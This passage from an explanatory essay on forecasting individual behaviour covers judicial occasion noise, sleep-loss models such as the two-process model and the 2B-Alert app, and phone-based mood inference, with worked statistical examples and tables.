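Whether an influence is unfair also depends on what it is. A prisoner's criminal record may fairly shift the probability of parole by 20 points, because the law tells judges to consider it, but the outcome of a football game should not shift it at all. A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on one group. Eren and Mocan found that black defendants bore most of the extra punishment after unexpected football losses.

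A court can act on such an effect without forecasting any individual ruling. Suppose that a session has 20 cases and that tiredness explains the whole decline in the follow-up parole study. A break after the tenth case would then move each of the last ten prisoners ten places closer to the previous break and raise his chance of parole by 13.8 percentage points, leading to about 1.4 more releases. The break would take about half an hour. The decline alone doesn't show whether the extra releases would be good decisions, because judges could be too harsh late in a session or too lenient at the start.

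The cause of the decline matters for scheduling more than for forecasting. A lawyer who only wants to predict the next ruling can use the case's position in the session even if judges never tire. But if the decline comes from session planning, as in Glöckner's simulation, an extra break will only move the same rulings to different times of day. If it comes from putting unrepresented prisoners last, giving them lawyers would help them more than giving the judge a meal break. A court could find out by randomizing the order of cases and the times of breaks for a few months. A random order would also be fairer in the meantime, because no group of prisoners would always get the worst places.

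In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects that writers on law and AI use the parole study to justify automated decision aids, although the effect is doubtful. Even if the effect of meal breaks were well established, it would be a better argument for giving judges more breaks than for replacing their judgement.

### Occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in their book *Noise*, call such influences a source of occasion noise, which is the variation that arises when the same person judges the same case differently on different occasions for irrelevant reasons. They distinguish it from two lasting differences between judges. Some judges are harsher than others on average, which they call level noise. Judges also differ in which cases they treat harshly, and this is stable pattern noise. For example, a judge who is generally lenient might always be strict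 with shoplifters. If the three sources are unrelated, their variances add up:

total variance between rulings on the same case = level noise + stable pattern noise + occasion noise.

The book illustrates this with a study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Differences in the judges' average harshness had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, as did the remaining variation (their squares add up to roughly the square of 3.4). Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the remaining variation mixes stable pattern noise with occasion noise. Separating the two would take a retest, like Wang and Wilson's repeated slot-machine games, which isn't possible with real hearings.

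A forecaster can learn a judge's average harshness and her attitude to shoplifters from enough of her past rulings. Uncertainty about these lasting differences between judges is therefore epistemic for a lawyer who knows which judge will hear the case. Occasion noise, like a survey respondent's mood next month, is closer to aleatoric uncertainty unless the lawyer can observe its causes on the day.

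Studies of weather and football measure only the part of occasion noise that has a known cause, and the total could be much larger. Suppose a judge would decide 20% of her cases differently if she heard them afresh on another day. If the two decisions are independent, the average of 2p(1 − p) over her cases is 0.20. A forecaster who knows everything about the judge and the case, but nothing about the day, then has an expected Brier score of 0.10 at best. Knowing about a cause as strong as the disputed temperature effect would improve that score by about 0.0005, so it would take about 200 unrelated causes of that size to explain all of the judge's inconsistency. If occasion noise comes from many small causes, a bounded predictor should treat it as chance, even if every cause is real. This would change if a few strong causes, such as illness or a badly disturbed night, accounted for most of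 the noise.

### Defendants' faces

Some of what looks like a judge's mood may be a lasting reaction to something that nobody recorded about the case. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for such a reaction in bail decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained an algorithm to predict the decisions from defendants' mugshots alone. The mugshots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. Demographic facts such as race did not explain this result, nor did facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness.

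An algorithm of this kind gives a probability but no reason. To find one, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated artificial faces and gradually altered each until the algorithm's forecast changed. They then showed people pairs of these faces and asked how they differed. One answer was that the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail looked better groomed. When the researchers repeated the procedure to find a second feature, people noticed that these faces were also fuller. Other people then rated the real photographs of defendants for both features. Judges had been less likely to jail defendants who were well groomed or full-faced.

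Without the photographs, an analyst would have counted this variation as part of the judges' unexplained inconsistency. But a defendant's face changes little from one day to the next, so the judge's reaction to it isn't occasion noise and would probably recur at a second hearing. The reaction is also easy to model, because the police have already taken the picture. However, half of the predictable variation may be a small share of all the variation, if most of it is unpredictable. The result also doesn't prove that grooming itself sways judges, because a defendant who looks unkempt in the photograph may be homeless or ill, and the judge may be responding to other signs of that in court.

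The photograph can help forecast the ruling, but a court should be wary of using it to forecast whether the defendant will return for trial. If the "predicted judge" in New York had used photographs, it might have predicted the judges' decisions more accurately by learning to jail badly groomed people more often.

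## Alertness after lost sleep

Knowing when a judge last had a meal break barely improves a forecast of the next ruling. Tiredness has a much larger effect on how quickly people notice and react to things, and sleep researchers can forecast this effect for an individual hours ahead. Tiredness is therefore a good test of when a temporary state is worth modelling.

### The psychomotor vigilance test

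Most of this research uses the psychomotor vigilance test. A person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a running counter appears, at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds (Abe, 2025, *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos*). Researchers usually report the average reaction time or the number of lapses, which are responses slower than half a second.

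The test suits repeated measurement because people don't get better at it with practice. According to the *Foreword* to a 2023 collection of papers honouring its inventor, David Dinges, it requires no learning. Dinges thinks lapses happen because the processes that start sleep keep interrupting a tired person's attention. If he is right, a forecaster may be able to predict how many lapses the person will have in ten minutes, but will find it much harder to predict which appearances of the counter the person will miss.

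The effect of sleep loss on the test is large. In a US Army trial reported in *2B-Alert App* (2018), Reifman, Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept 21 people awake for 62 hours and had them take a five-minute version every three hours. Average reaction times after 40 hours awake were about 1.9 standard deviations longer than in the first 16 hours. If a share p of all tests comes from people this short of sleep, and d is the difference in standard deviations, knowing which tests they are gives

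R² = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²).

With half of the tests in each group, R² is 0.47, compared with about 0.01 for the judges' position in the session in the more recent parole study. But if only one test in fifty follows such extreme sleep loss, R² falls to 0.06, so knowing about sleep loss would help a forecaster much less in an ordinary office than on a warship.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

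The standard forecasting tool is the two-process model, which the pharmacologist Alexander Borbély introduced in 1982. In *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022), he traces it to experiments on animals that had to make up for lost sleep at a time of day when they were normally active. Their need for sleep promoted sleep while their body clock promoted waking, and they recovered in two stages.

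The model represents the need for sleep as a "sleep pressure" S between 0 and 1, which rises while a person is awake and falls while she sleeps:

- awake: dS/dt = (1 − S) / 18.2
- asleep: dS/dt = −S / 4.2

For someone who starts with sleep pressure S₀, the equations give a pressure of 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2) after t hours awake and S₀e^(−t/4.2) after t hours asleep. Skeldon and Dijk (2025) use these two constants, 18.2 hours and 4.2 hours, in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*.

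The second process is the body clock, which makes people more alert at some hours than at others, however long they have been awake. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* combines the two processes into one measure of sleepiness,

B = S − 0.133x,

where x is the state of the clock. For a rough calculation, x can be a smooth wave that is lowest (−1) at 06:00, about the usual time for young adults, and highest (+1) at 18:00.

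In this example, a woman who normally sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 doesn't go to bed one night. On her normal schedule, her sleep pressure settles into a daily cycle between 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime.

| Time | Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Effect of the clock | Sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.13 | 0.22 |
| 17:00 | 10 | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| 23:00 | 16 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.59 |
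| 07:00 next day | 24 | 0.76 | +0.13 | 0.89 |
| 12:00 | 29 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 17:00 | 34 | 0.86 | −0.13 | 0.73 |

She is sleepiest around half past seven in the morning. By late afternoon she is less sleepy, although she has been awake ten hours longer. A forecaster who counted only hours awake would wrongly predict that she is sleepier in the afternoon. To convert sleepiness into lapses or reaction times in milliseconds, the forecaster also needs a starting level and a scale, which researchers estimate from test results. This form of the model does not include the grogginess people feel just after waking, but many later models do.

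### Two weeks of short nights

The model is less accurate when people sleep too little every night, because it implies that their alertness soon stops declining. If the same woman sleeps only six hours a night, her sleep pressure at bedtime rises from 0.62 to 0.69, almost entirely on the first day, and then stays there. With four hours a night, it levels off at 0.77 within about three days.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2003, 48 healthy adults spent 8, 6 or 4 hours in bed each night for two weeks, or stayed awake for three nights. Performance kept deteriorating over the two weeks in the 6-hour and 4-hour groups, and it deteriorated faster in the 4-hour group. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) also reports a steady increase in lapses over a week with three hours in bed each night.

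In the two-week experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, the group limited to six hours of sleep a night became as impaired as people who had missed one night. Only the four-hour group reached the level of two missed nights, on two of the tasks. People often quote the experiment as showing that six hours is as bad as missing two nights, but soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that the researchers' summary combined the two groups.

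In the study, lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total hours a person had spent awake beyond about 15.8 at a stretch. Someone awake for 18 hours a day exceeds this threshold by 2.2 hours daily, or about 30 hours over two weeks. Someone who misses one night's sleep and stays up until the next evening has been awake for 40 hours and exceeds it by about 24. These totals roughly fit the comparison between the 6-hour group and one missed night.

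The original model's failure here is a learning error, because the forecaster knew how long everyone had slept but used the wrong rule. *Sleep and Performance Prediction Modeling*, a textbook chapter by Hursh, Balkin and Van Dongen, describes newer models that allow for the cumulative effects of short nights.

### Stable differences in vulnerability

A model that is right about the average can still be badly wrong about one person. *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* summarises earlier studies in which about a third of healthy adults performed much worse after even moderate sleep loss, another third performed moderately worse, and the rest hardly changed. A group model has to treat these differences as chance, but they might come from something temporary, such as how well each person had slept the week before, or from something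 lasting.

An experiment published in 2004 tested this by keeping 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions, at least two weeks apart. In the week before two of these sessions they spent 12 hours a night in bed, and before the other only 6, which made a difference of about four hours' sleep a night. The researchers compared the two sessions that followed long nights. They split the variance in each measure into differences between people and differences between one person's two sessions, and calculated

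share due to the person = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person).

For lapses on a 20-minute vigilance test, lasting differences between people had a variance of 286 and the remaining variance was 138, so lasting differences accounted for 67% of the total. On the other measures, they accounted for 78% to 92%. The estimates for lapses are imprecise because they come from only 19 people (the researchers excluded two who kept pressing the button too early).

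Sleep in the previous week mattered far less than differences between people. Four extra hours a night reduced lapses by an estimated 2.7 per test, which was not distinguishable from zero, while the standard deviation between people was about 17 to 19 lapses. Some people consistently cope better than others without sleep.

Nobody has found a reliable way to identify these people in advance. Age, sex, usual sleep length and a long list of personality traits did not predict lapses in the 2004 experiment. Lapses during the first, rested hours accounted for only about a third of the variance between people. The differences are partly inherited. *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* cites a twin study in which 56% of the variance in vigilance lay between pairs of identical twins, compared with 15% for fraternal twins, but notes that definitive predictors have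 yet to be discovered. For now, researchers have to test a person after sleep loss to find out how well that person copes with it.

### Updating a forecast with a person's own tests

A forecaster who has tested someone before should not rely entirely on her earlier results, because they partly reflect how she happened to do that day. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the best forecast lies between the group average m and her own average ȳ from n earlier sessions:

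forecast = m + w(ȳ − m), where w = 286n / (286n + 138).

The table applies this to a woman who has averaged 60 lapses per test, in a group that averages 30. The last column gives the standard deviation of the forecast errors across many people, assuming the variances from the 2004 experiment are right.

| Earlier sessions without sleep | Weight on her own results | Forecast for her | Typical error |
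|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 50 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 54 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 57 | 12.8 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 60 | 11.7 |

In the group model, the whole variance of 424 looks aleatoric before anyone has tested her. Most of it turns out to be epistemic, and one earlier session removes nearly half of the total. The remaining 138 may include causes that nobody measured, such as how bored she was, so it isn't necessarily all chance. Lapses also rose from session to session in the 2004 experiment, by about 9 in the second and 6 more in the third. The researchers had to remove this trend before comparing individuals, and a forecaster would have to add it back.

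Van Dongen, Maislin and Dinges (2004), in *Dealing with Inter-Individual Differences in the Temporal Dynamics of Fatigue and Performance*, called for fatigue models that take such differences into account. The methods that followed do not wait for a person to complete a whole session. They update the two-process model, or a relative of it, after each test. In the notation of *Prediction Accuracy in Multivariate Repeated-Measures Bayesian Forecasting Models*, the result of the j-th test is

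y_j = f(t_j, θ) + ε_j,

where f is the model's forecast for time t_j, θ stands for the person's own characteristics and ε_j is the error. The forecaster then proceeds as follows:

1. Test a group of people and estimate how θ varies among them. This distribution, p(θ), is the prior.
2. Give a new person the group forecast, since nothing is known about her yet.
3. After each test, shift weight towards the values of θ that make her results more probable, using p(θ | y₁, …, y_m) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | θ) × … × p(y_m | θ).
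4. Forecast a later time by averaging the model's forecasts over all values of θ with the new weights, and repeat when the next result arrives.

Van Dongen, Mott and colleagues (2007), in *Optimization of biomathematical model predictions for cognitive performance impairment in individuals*, estimated five quantities for each person. Three were lasting traits: how fast sleep pressure builds up, how strongly the body clock affects her, and how well she performs in general. The other two described her state at the start: her sleep pressure and the position of her body clock. A forecaster can reuse the trait estimates on later occasions but has to estimate the state again each time.

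The prior came from 10 people kept awake for 88 hours. The researchers then simulated forecasts for three others from the same experiment, looking 24 hours ahead after each new test. The forecasts became more accurate as results accumulated, and their 95% intervals narrowed. The forecasts were still considerably better than the standard model's when the researchers left out many of the tests or changed the starting state. However, three people is a very small sample, and the method applied only to long periods awake with a steady body clock.

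### The 2B-Alert trial

The US Army trial tested the approach in real time with its phone app, 2B-Alert, which contains the vigilance test and a model that also accounts for caffeine. The 21 participants spent 13 days at home, sleeping nearly eight hours a night and taking five or six tests a day. They then went without sleep for 62 hours in a laboratory. After each test, the app updated its forecast for that person.

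Reifman and colleagues judged the app by its forecasts for the last 24 hours. After 12 tests without sleep, its average error was within about 10 milliseconds of the error from a model fitted afterwards to each person's complete results. By the end, the app's average error was 46 milliseconds. Most of that error would have remained even with hindsight, so better forecasts would need a different model or information the app didn't have.

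The tests at home gave the app almost no information about how people would respond to sleep loss, even though each participant had taken about 70 of them. People who are vulnerable to sleep loss and people who are resilient to it can perform much the same when rested. As with the gym's attendance records, better forecasts required a different kind of data, which a dozen tests during sleep loss provided.

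### What the forecast costs

A forecaster using such an app needs the person's sleep times, caffeine intake and some of her test results. Twelve five-minute tests take an hour, but people in the trial had to stay awake for 36 hours to complete them, which few employers could ask for. Reifman and colleagues report that an earlier version of the method could estimate a person's response to lost sleep from less than a week of nights with three hours in bed. They did not know whether it would also work with five hours in bed, which is much more common.

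Testing is less of a burden on people who would lose sleep anyway, such as soldiers and junior doctors, who could take the tests during their usual night shifts. A shorter test also helps, though it is less sensitive. *Adaptation across consecutive night shifts at 71°N*, a 2026 field study in the Arctic, used a three-minute version, which probably made participants more willing to take it but may miss impairments that appear only in longer sessions.

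Wearable devices can record sleep without a diary. Reifman and colleagues found that an error of half an hour every day in the sleep record changed the forecasts by at most 10%, but larger errors are possible. *Partial sleep deprivation with a 2-h time-in-bed may not change divergent thinking*, a 2026 study that used Fitbits, cites a test in which the device's classification of sleep and wakefulness agreed with laboratory recordings 76% of the time. In one trial that combined a Fitbit with short tests on a phone, participants completed about 80% of the requested tasks, and individual forecasts of mental sharpness consistently outperformed group forecasts.

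A device that only records sleep cannot replace the vigilance test, because two people may perform very differently after the same night's sleep. Researchers are therefore looking for signs of impairment that can be detected without a button-pressing test. Abe's editorial discusses forecasts made from videos of people's faces. *Exploring the feasibility of modeling next-day fatigue and sleepiness* (2026) used sleep trackers to estimate how tired patients and healthy people said they felt, with up to 36 days of data per person. Success at forecasting people's own ratings would be weak evidence of success at forecasting their lapses, and vice versa.

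### Naps, caffeine and rosters

A forecast of alertness is useful when someone can still change the timing of sleep or work. In the two-process model, the woman who misses a night has a sleepiness of 0.89 at 07:00. A nap from 21:00 to 23:00 the evening before lowers this to 0.72, and a nap from 03:00 to 05:00 lowers it to 0.62, about the level at a normal bedtime. The later nap looks better if she has to drive at 07:00, but she can't take it if she is on duty at 04:00.

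With the 2B-Alert app, a soldier can enter possible naps and doses of caffeine and see their predicted effect on her reaction times up to four days ahead. A dial turns from green to yellow when the predicted impairment matches that caused by a blood alcohol level of 0.06%, and to red at 0.08%. The related web tool described in *2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also searches for good times to take caffeine.

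Knowing who is vulnerable helps with assigning work. Suppose a captain has to choose one of two equally tired sailors to watch a radar screen, and each has been through one earlier test session without sleep. Picking the one who had fewer lapses would avoid about 8 lapses per 20-minute test on average, compared with picking at random. This estimate again uses the variances from the 2004 experiment. The reduction is about three times the estimated benefit of four extra hours' sleep a night for a week. If there is only one sailor and the watch can't wait, knowing how vulnerable that sailor is doesn't help with this decision.

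Airlines mostly use group forecasts. *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* describes a model that adds grogginess after waking to the two original processes and is now central to the Boeing Alertness Monitor, which advises airlines on crew rosters. A planner who draws up a roster before knowing who will fly has little use for individual forecasts and can compare rosters by their average effect. But safety depends on the particular pilots flying, and a roster that is acceptable on average may leave the most vulnerable pilots badly impaired. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* lists the inability to predict fatigue in individuals among the main weaknesses of the models used in civil and military aviation.

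Even forecasts of average performance may need correcting for a particular group. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* tested four models, including the one behind 2B-Alert, on a crew in a 45-day simulated space mission with five hours of sleep on some nights and eight on others. All four predicted more lapses than the crew had. After rescaling, they followed the average pattern over the day but were still inaccurate at midday and before bedtime on days after short nights. A planner could have used the original forecasts to find the worst time of day, but would have cancelled work unnecessarily if they had used them to enforce a limit on the number of lapses.

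### From reaction times to choices

People's reports of how tired they are do not reliably show how impaired they are. In the two-week experiment, participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed while their performance kept getting worse, and the ratings did not clearly differ between people allowed six hours in bed and those allowed four. The 2004 experiment also found that the people who felt worst were not necessarily those with the most lapses. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* (2016), Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues found that 17 young adults on an artificial schedule of 43-hour "days" were only partly aware of their own impairment. A tired driver's confidence that she is fit to drive is therefore weak evidence that she is.

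Lapses are also an imperfect guide to other mental abilities. In the 2004 experiment, differences between people fell into three largely separate groups: how they felt, how they did on tasks such as arithmetic, and how well they sustained attention, so someone could be resilient in one and vulnerable in another. The 2026 Fitbit study suggests that a night of only two hours in bed may not change how young men perform on tests of creative thinking and insight. Daily timing seems more consistent across measures than the size of the effect. *Working around the Clock* found that feelings of sleepiness and performance on different tasks reached their best and worst points at about the same times of day.

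Reifman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far their forecasts extend beyond simple reactions. This is a serious gap for a forecaster who wants to predict what a tired person will choose. Sleep loss might make her choose more erratically without changing what she prefers, in which case the forecaster should predict the same option with less confidence. It might instead push her towards the easier option, as Danziger and colleagues suspected of tired judges, which could change the option the forecaster should predict. Or she might take longer to reach the same choice. Wang and Wilson's repeated slot-machine games could distinguish these possibilities, which a vigilance test cannot do, if the same people played them after a normal night and again after a night without sleep.

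## Mood inferred from a phone

A person's mood is harder for a forecaster to observe than their bedtime, and it can change several times a day. Smartphones seem to offer a way to measure it, because they record whom their owners call, where they go and how late at night they unlock the screen. Inferring mood this way is worth the effort only if the phone data reveal enough about mood and mood has a large enough effect on the behaviour being forecast.

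### How much one person varies

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States*, Fleeson (2001) reports three studies in which people repeatedly described their current behaviour over two or three weeks of everyday life. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every major personality trait, so someone might be talkative at lunch and silent by evening. Yet the differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable, and how much each person varied was also stable.

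Averages of moments are steadier than single moments for the same reason that averages of several terms' grades are steadier than one term's. Suppose lasting differences between people account for half of the variance in how sociable they are at a given moment. If the moments are otherwise independent, the correlation across people is 0.50 between two single moments, 0.83 between two averages of five, and 0.99 between two averages of 70 (five reports a day for two weeks). In practice, the correlation rises more slowly as reports are added, because moods last for hours and reports from the same afternoon partly repeat each other.

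*Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. A forecaster who knows a woman's distribution can say how often she will be very sociable, but not whether she will be at three o'clock tomorrow. Her mood at the time might provide some of the missing information.

### MoodScope and an attempt to repeat it

In *MoodScope*, LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues (2013) had 32 people in China and the United States rate their mood four times a day for two months, on separate five-point scales for pleasure and activeness. An app recorded their calls, texts, emails, websites, locations and use of other apps. The researchers fitted a regression for each person to forecast each day's average mood. To test this method, they left out one day at a time and forecast that day's mood from the other days.

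The personal models came within half a point of the day's pleasure rating 93% of the time. Always guessing the person's average was that close 73% of the time, and a single model trained on other people was that close 66% of the time. The personal models had a mean squared error of 0.075, compared with 0.242 for guessing the average.

However, LiKamWa and colleagues chose each model's features from 128 candidates using only about 60 days of data. Even if none of the candidates were related to mood, the best of them would typically show a correlation of about 0.35 with it over 60 days by chance. The researchers do not say whether they repeated the selection each time they left out a day. If they selected the features once, using all the days, then the left-out day had already influenced the selection, and the 93% is too high.

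In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (2016), Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues tried the method on 27 Dutch students over six weeks. They limited each model to eight features to reduce the role of luck. The table shows how often each forecast came within half a point of the day's rating.

| Forecast | Overall mood (1 to 10) | Pleasure | Arousal |
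|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 57% | 76% | 54% |
| The student's own average | 62% | 85% | 63% |
| Regression on the last two days' moods | 64% | 83% | 63% |

The phone models did worse than both simple forecasts, although they could also use the last two days' moods. They also did worse when the researchers trained them only on earlier days and forecast the next one, as an app would have to. Asselbergs and colleagues had no data on emails, websites or locations, and they had fewer days of data than the original study. But they doubt that the missing data would have changed the result, because a method that picks up chance patterns will also pick them up in additional features.

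A model that works for one group may also fail for the next. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected ten weeks of phone and Fitbit data from students in each of four years, with 497 students in total. They tested how well 18 algorithms could predict whether a student's questionnaire showed at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, which change more slowly than daily mood. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of an algorithm's accuracy on students with symptoms and its accuracy on students without them, so guessing scores 0.50. The best algorithm scored 0.69 when trained on earlier weeks from the same students. On a year that was not in its training data, it scored 0.50, and no algorithm scored above 0.55.

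The 0.69 may come partly from recognising students rather than symptoms. With 50 days of data per person, a simple program could tell which of 705 participants a day's records came from 46% of the time, counting a student who took part in two years as two participants. An algorithm that can identify a student can repeat that student's usual answer without finding any sign of depression in the data.

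### Beating the person's usual mood

This problem is common enough that DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, proposed a measure to detect it. Their "user lift" is the error from always guessing a person's usual state, minus the model's error. It is positive only if the model predicts some of the changes in that person's state. In six tests with location data, no model had a user lift significantly above zero. One model, for example, misclassified 29.1% of students' days as stressful or not, compared with 29.2% for guessing each student's usual state. About 77% of the studies they reviewed did not report this baseline.

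The choice of baseline matters because people differ so much in their usual mood. DeMasi and colleagues found that guessing each person's average could explain more than 80% of the variance in some mood measures. A model with an R² of 0.80 might therefore fail to tell anyone's good days from their bad ones.

More recent studies make the comparison and find small gains. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, asked 133 adults about their feelings five times a day for two weeks. For negative feelings, predicting later answers from each person's average gave an R² of 0.402. A neural network that also used phone data and recent moods reached 0.452, which means about 8% less squared error. For positive feelings, the average scored 0.361 and the network 0.325, so the extra information did not help. Zhu and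 colleagues credit the phone data with a modest improvement for negative feelings, but some of that improvement may have come from the data on recent moods. Labelling places as home, work or a partner's house made no reliable difference, and neither did summarising the phone data over one hour instead of 48.

*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studied 242 outpatients in Berlin with conditions such as depression and anxiety, using a smartwatch as well as a phone. Models adapted to each patient did much better than models that treated all patients alike. But the best of them only marginally beat guessing the patient's average, even though patients might be expected to have larger mood swings, which could make their moods easier to forecast.

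*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared forecasts on seven datasets from health apps. In four of them, the best simple rule was to repeat the user's last answer, and in the other three it was to predict the user's average. These rules sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models.

Researchers have also begun applying language models to phone data. In *PULSE* (2026), a study of cancer survivors, a language model can request summaries of a person's behaviour and comparisons with her own baseline, since 500 steps may be normal for one person and a sign of trouble for another. *OAK-Mind* (2026) proposes to infer changes in mental health without training a model for the task. A language model already contains general knowledge, such as the link between poor sleep and depression, so it may need fewer answers from the person. That would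 reduce learning error, but not the error from events the phone did not record, such as an argument at breakfast. When Park and colleagues switched their simulated survey respondents to a much newer language model, accuracy barely rose, and a lack of information may limit mood forecasts in the same way. A fair test would compare the language model with the average of the same past answers.

### From sensor to mood to behaviour

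A forecaster of behaviour faces a further problem, because mood is only one influence on what people do. Let S be an estimate of mood from the phone, M the actual mood and B the behaviour. Standardise all three, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that

M = aS + u and B = bM + v,

where u and v stand for everything else and are unrelated to S. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

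B = abS + bu + v.

If the phone's estimate has a correlation of a with mood, mood has a correlation of b with the behaviour, and the estimate is related to the behaviour only through mood, then the correlation between the estimate and the behaviour is ab. The estimate therefore explains a²b² of the variance in the behaviour. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, the estimate explains 9% of the variance in mood and mood explains 4% of the variance in the behaviour, so the estimate explains 9% of 4%, or 0.36%, of the variance in the behaviour.

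The correlation of 0.3 is about as good as the best result above. The network of Zhu and colleagues removed 8% of the remaining error, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29 with the ups and downs in a person's mood. A correlation of 0.8 is plausible if the forecaster asks about mood directly, because the negative-feelings score in the same study had a within-person reliability of 0.64, and the square root of reliability is the score's correlation with whatever the questions jointly measure. The effect of 0.2 on behaviour is an assumption, and the true value will depend on the behaviour.

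Suppose the behaviour is how long the gym member exercises each day, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. On days when her mood is one standard deviation better than usual, she exercises four minutes longer. A forecaster who knew her mood perfectly could reduce the typical error of 20 minutes by about 24 seconds. Asking her about her mood would reduce it by about 15 seconds, and using the phone's estimate would reduce it by about two seconds.

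The calculation assumes that the phone data are related to the behaviour only through mood, but they are often related in other ways. If the phone's location shows that she is at an airport, the gym can predict that she won't visit without estimating her mood. In such cases a forecaster can regress behaviour directly on the phone data, which contain all the information in the mood estimate. Estimating mood first is still useful when there are few records of the behaviour. Other people's data can show how to combine 128 phone features into one estimate of mood, so the forecaster has to learn only one coefficient instead of 128.

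### When an added feature pays

Learning even one coefficient takes data. Suppose a forecaster is considering adding a feature, x, to a linear regression, and x is standardised and unrelated to the existing features. If its true coefficient is β, leaving x out adds βx to the error of each forecast. The average of (βx)² is β², which is also the amount that x could add to R², because the behaviour has a variance of 1.

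If the forecaster includes x, this error disappears, but the estimate of β will be slightly wrong. With n observations, its error has a variance of about s²/n, where s² is the variance in behaviour that the larger model leaves unexplained. The wrong coefficient multiplies x in every new forecast, so it adds s²/n to the average squared error. Adding the feature therefore helps on average only if

β² > s²/n, or n > s²/β².

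If there are no other features, the phone's estimate of mood has β² = 0.0036 and s² = 0.9964, so it breaks even at about 277 observations. A direct question has β² = (0.8 × 0.2)² = 0.0256 and s² = 0.9744, so it breaks even at about 38. With one observation a day, the phone's estimate starts to improve the forecast after about nine months, and the question does so in less than six weeks. The table shows the average change in R² on new days from adding each feature.

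| Observations | Phone estimate of mood | Asking the person |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | −0.023 | 0 |
| 70 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| 277 | 0 | +0.022 |
| 1,000 | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Unlimited | +0.0036 | +0.0256 |

The threshold is lower when the other features forecast behaviour better, because less noise then obscures the effect of mood. If those features already explain half of the variance in behaviour, the threshold for the phone estimate falls to about 138 observations.

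The rule assumes a linear effect, many more observations than features, and new days that resemble the old ones. It also assumes that the forecaster chose the feature in advance, which LiKamWa and colleagues did not do, and that observations are independent, which a person's days rarely are. If the mood estimate and the unexplained part of the behaviour each have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, the threshold rises from 277 to about 460.

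A forecaster can pool observations from many people if those people are similar enough. If mood affected everyone's exercise in the same way, 20 people could supply 277 observations in two weeks. But if some people exercise more when they are unhappy and others exercise less, the pooled effect could be close to zero. The forecaster would then need long records from each person. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* describes a study with daily ratings and phone data for up to a year, which would be just long enough. A compromise is to start with the average effect in other people and adjust it as the person's own data arrive, as the sleep forecasters did.

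### A false model that forecasts better

In this example, mood influences exercise, so a model without mood is false. With fewer than 277 observations, though, it forecasts better than a model that includes the phone's estimate of mood. Galit Shmueli (2010) explains why in *To Explain or to Predict?*, which divides a forecast's expected error into noise, bias from using the wrong model, and variance from estimating the model with limited data. A researcher who wants to explain behaviour tries above all to remove the bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept some bias to avoid a larger amount of variance.

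Shmueli cites a result by Wu and colleagues that a simpler regression tends to do better when the data are noisy (a large s² in the formula), the omitted effects are small (a small β²), the features are strongly correlated, or the sample is small (a small n). Correlation matters because a feature that overlaps with the others adds less to R² but still requires estimating another coefficient. If the day of the week already accounted for a quarter of the variance in the phone's estimate, the gain would fall to 0.0027 and the threshold would rise to about 370 observations.

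A feature can also be worth adding before anyone can show that it has an effect. With 277 observations, a conventional significance test would detect the effect of the phone estimate only about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,200 observations. A forecaster who adds only statistically significant features will therefore often leave out useful ones. With only 100 observations, a forecaster cannot tell from the data whether a feature is useful or harmful.

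### Questions, gaps, privacy and reactions to monitoring

The formula covers only the estimation of a coefficient, not the work of collecting the data. Even with a phone, people still have to answer questions, because a personal model learns from their own ratings. In the MoodScope study, a personal model with ten days of ratings was right only 40% of the time. Starting from other people's data raised this to 72%, about the same as guessing the person's average after two months. Three participants complained that four questions a day were too many. Asselbergs and colleagues paid their students according to how many questions they answered, and expect that many ordinary users would give up within six weeks.

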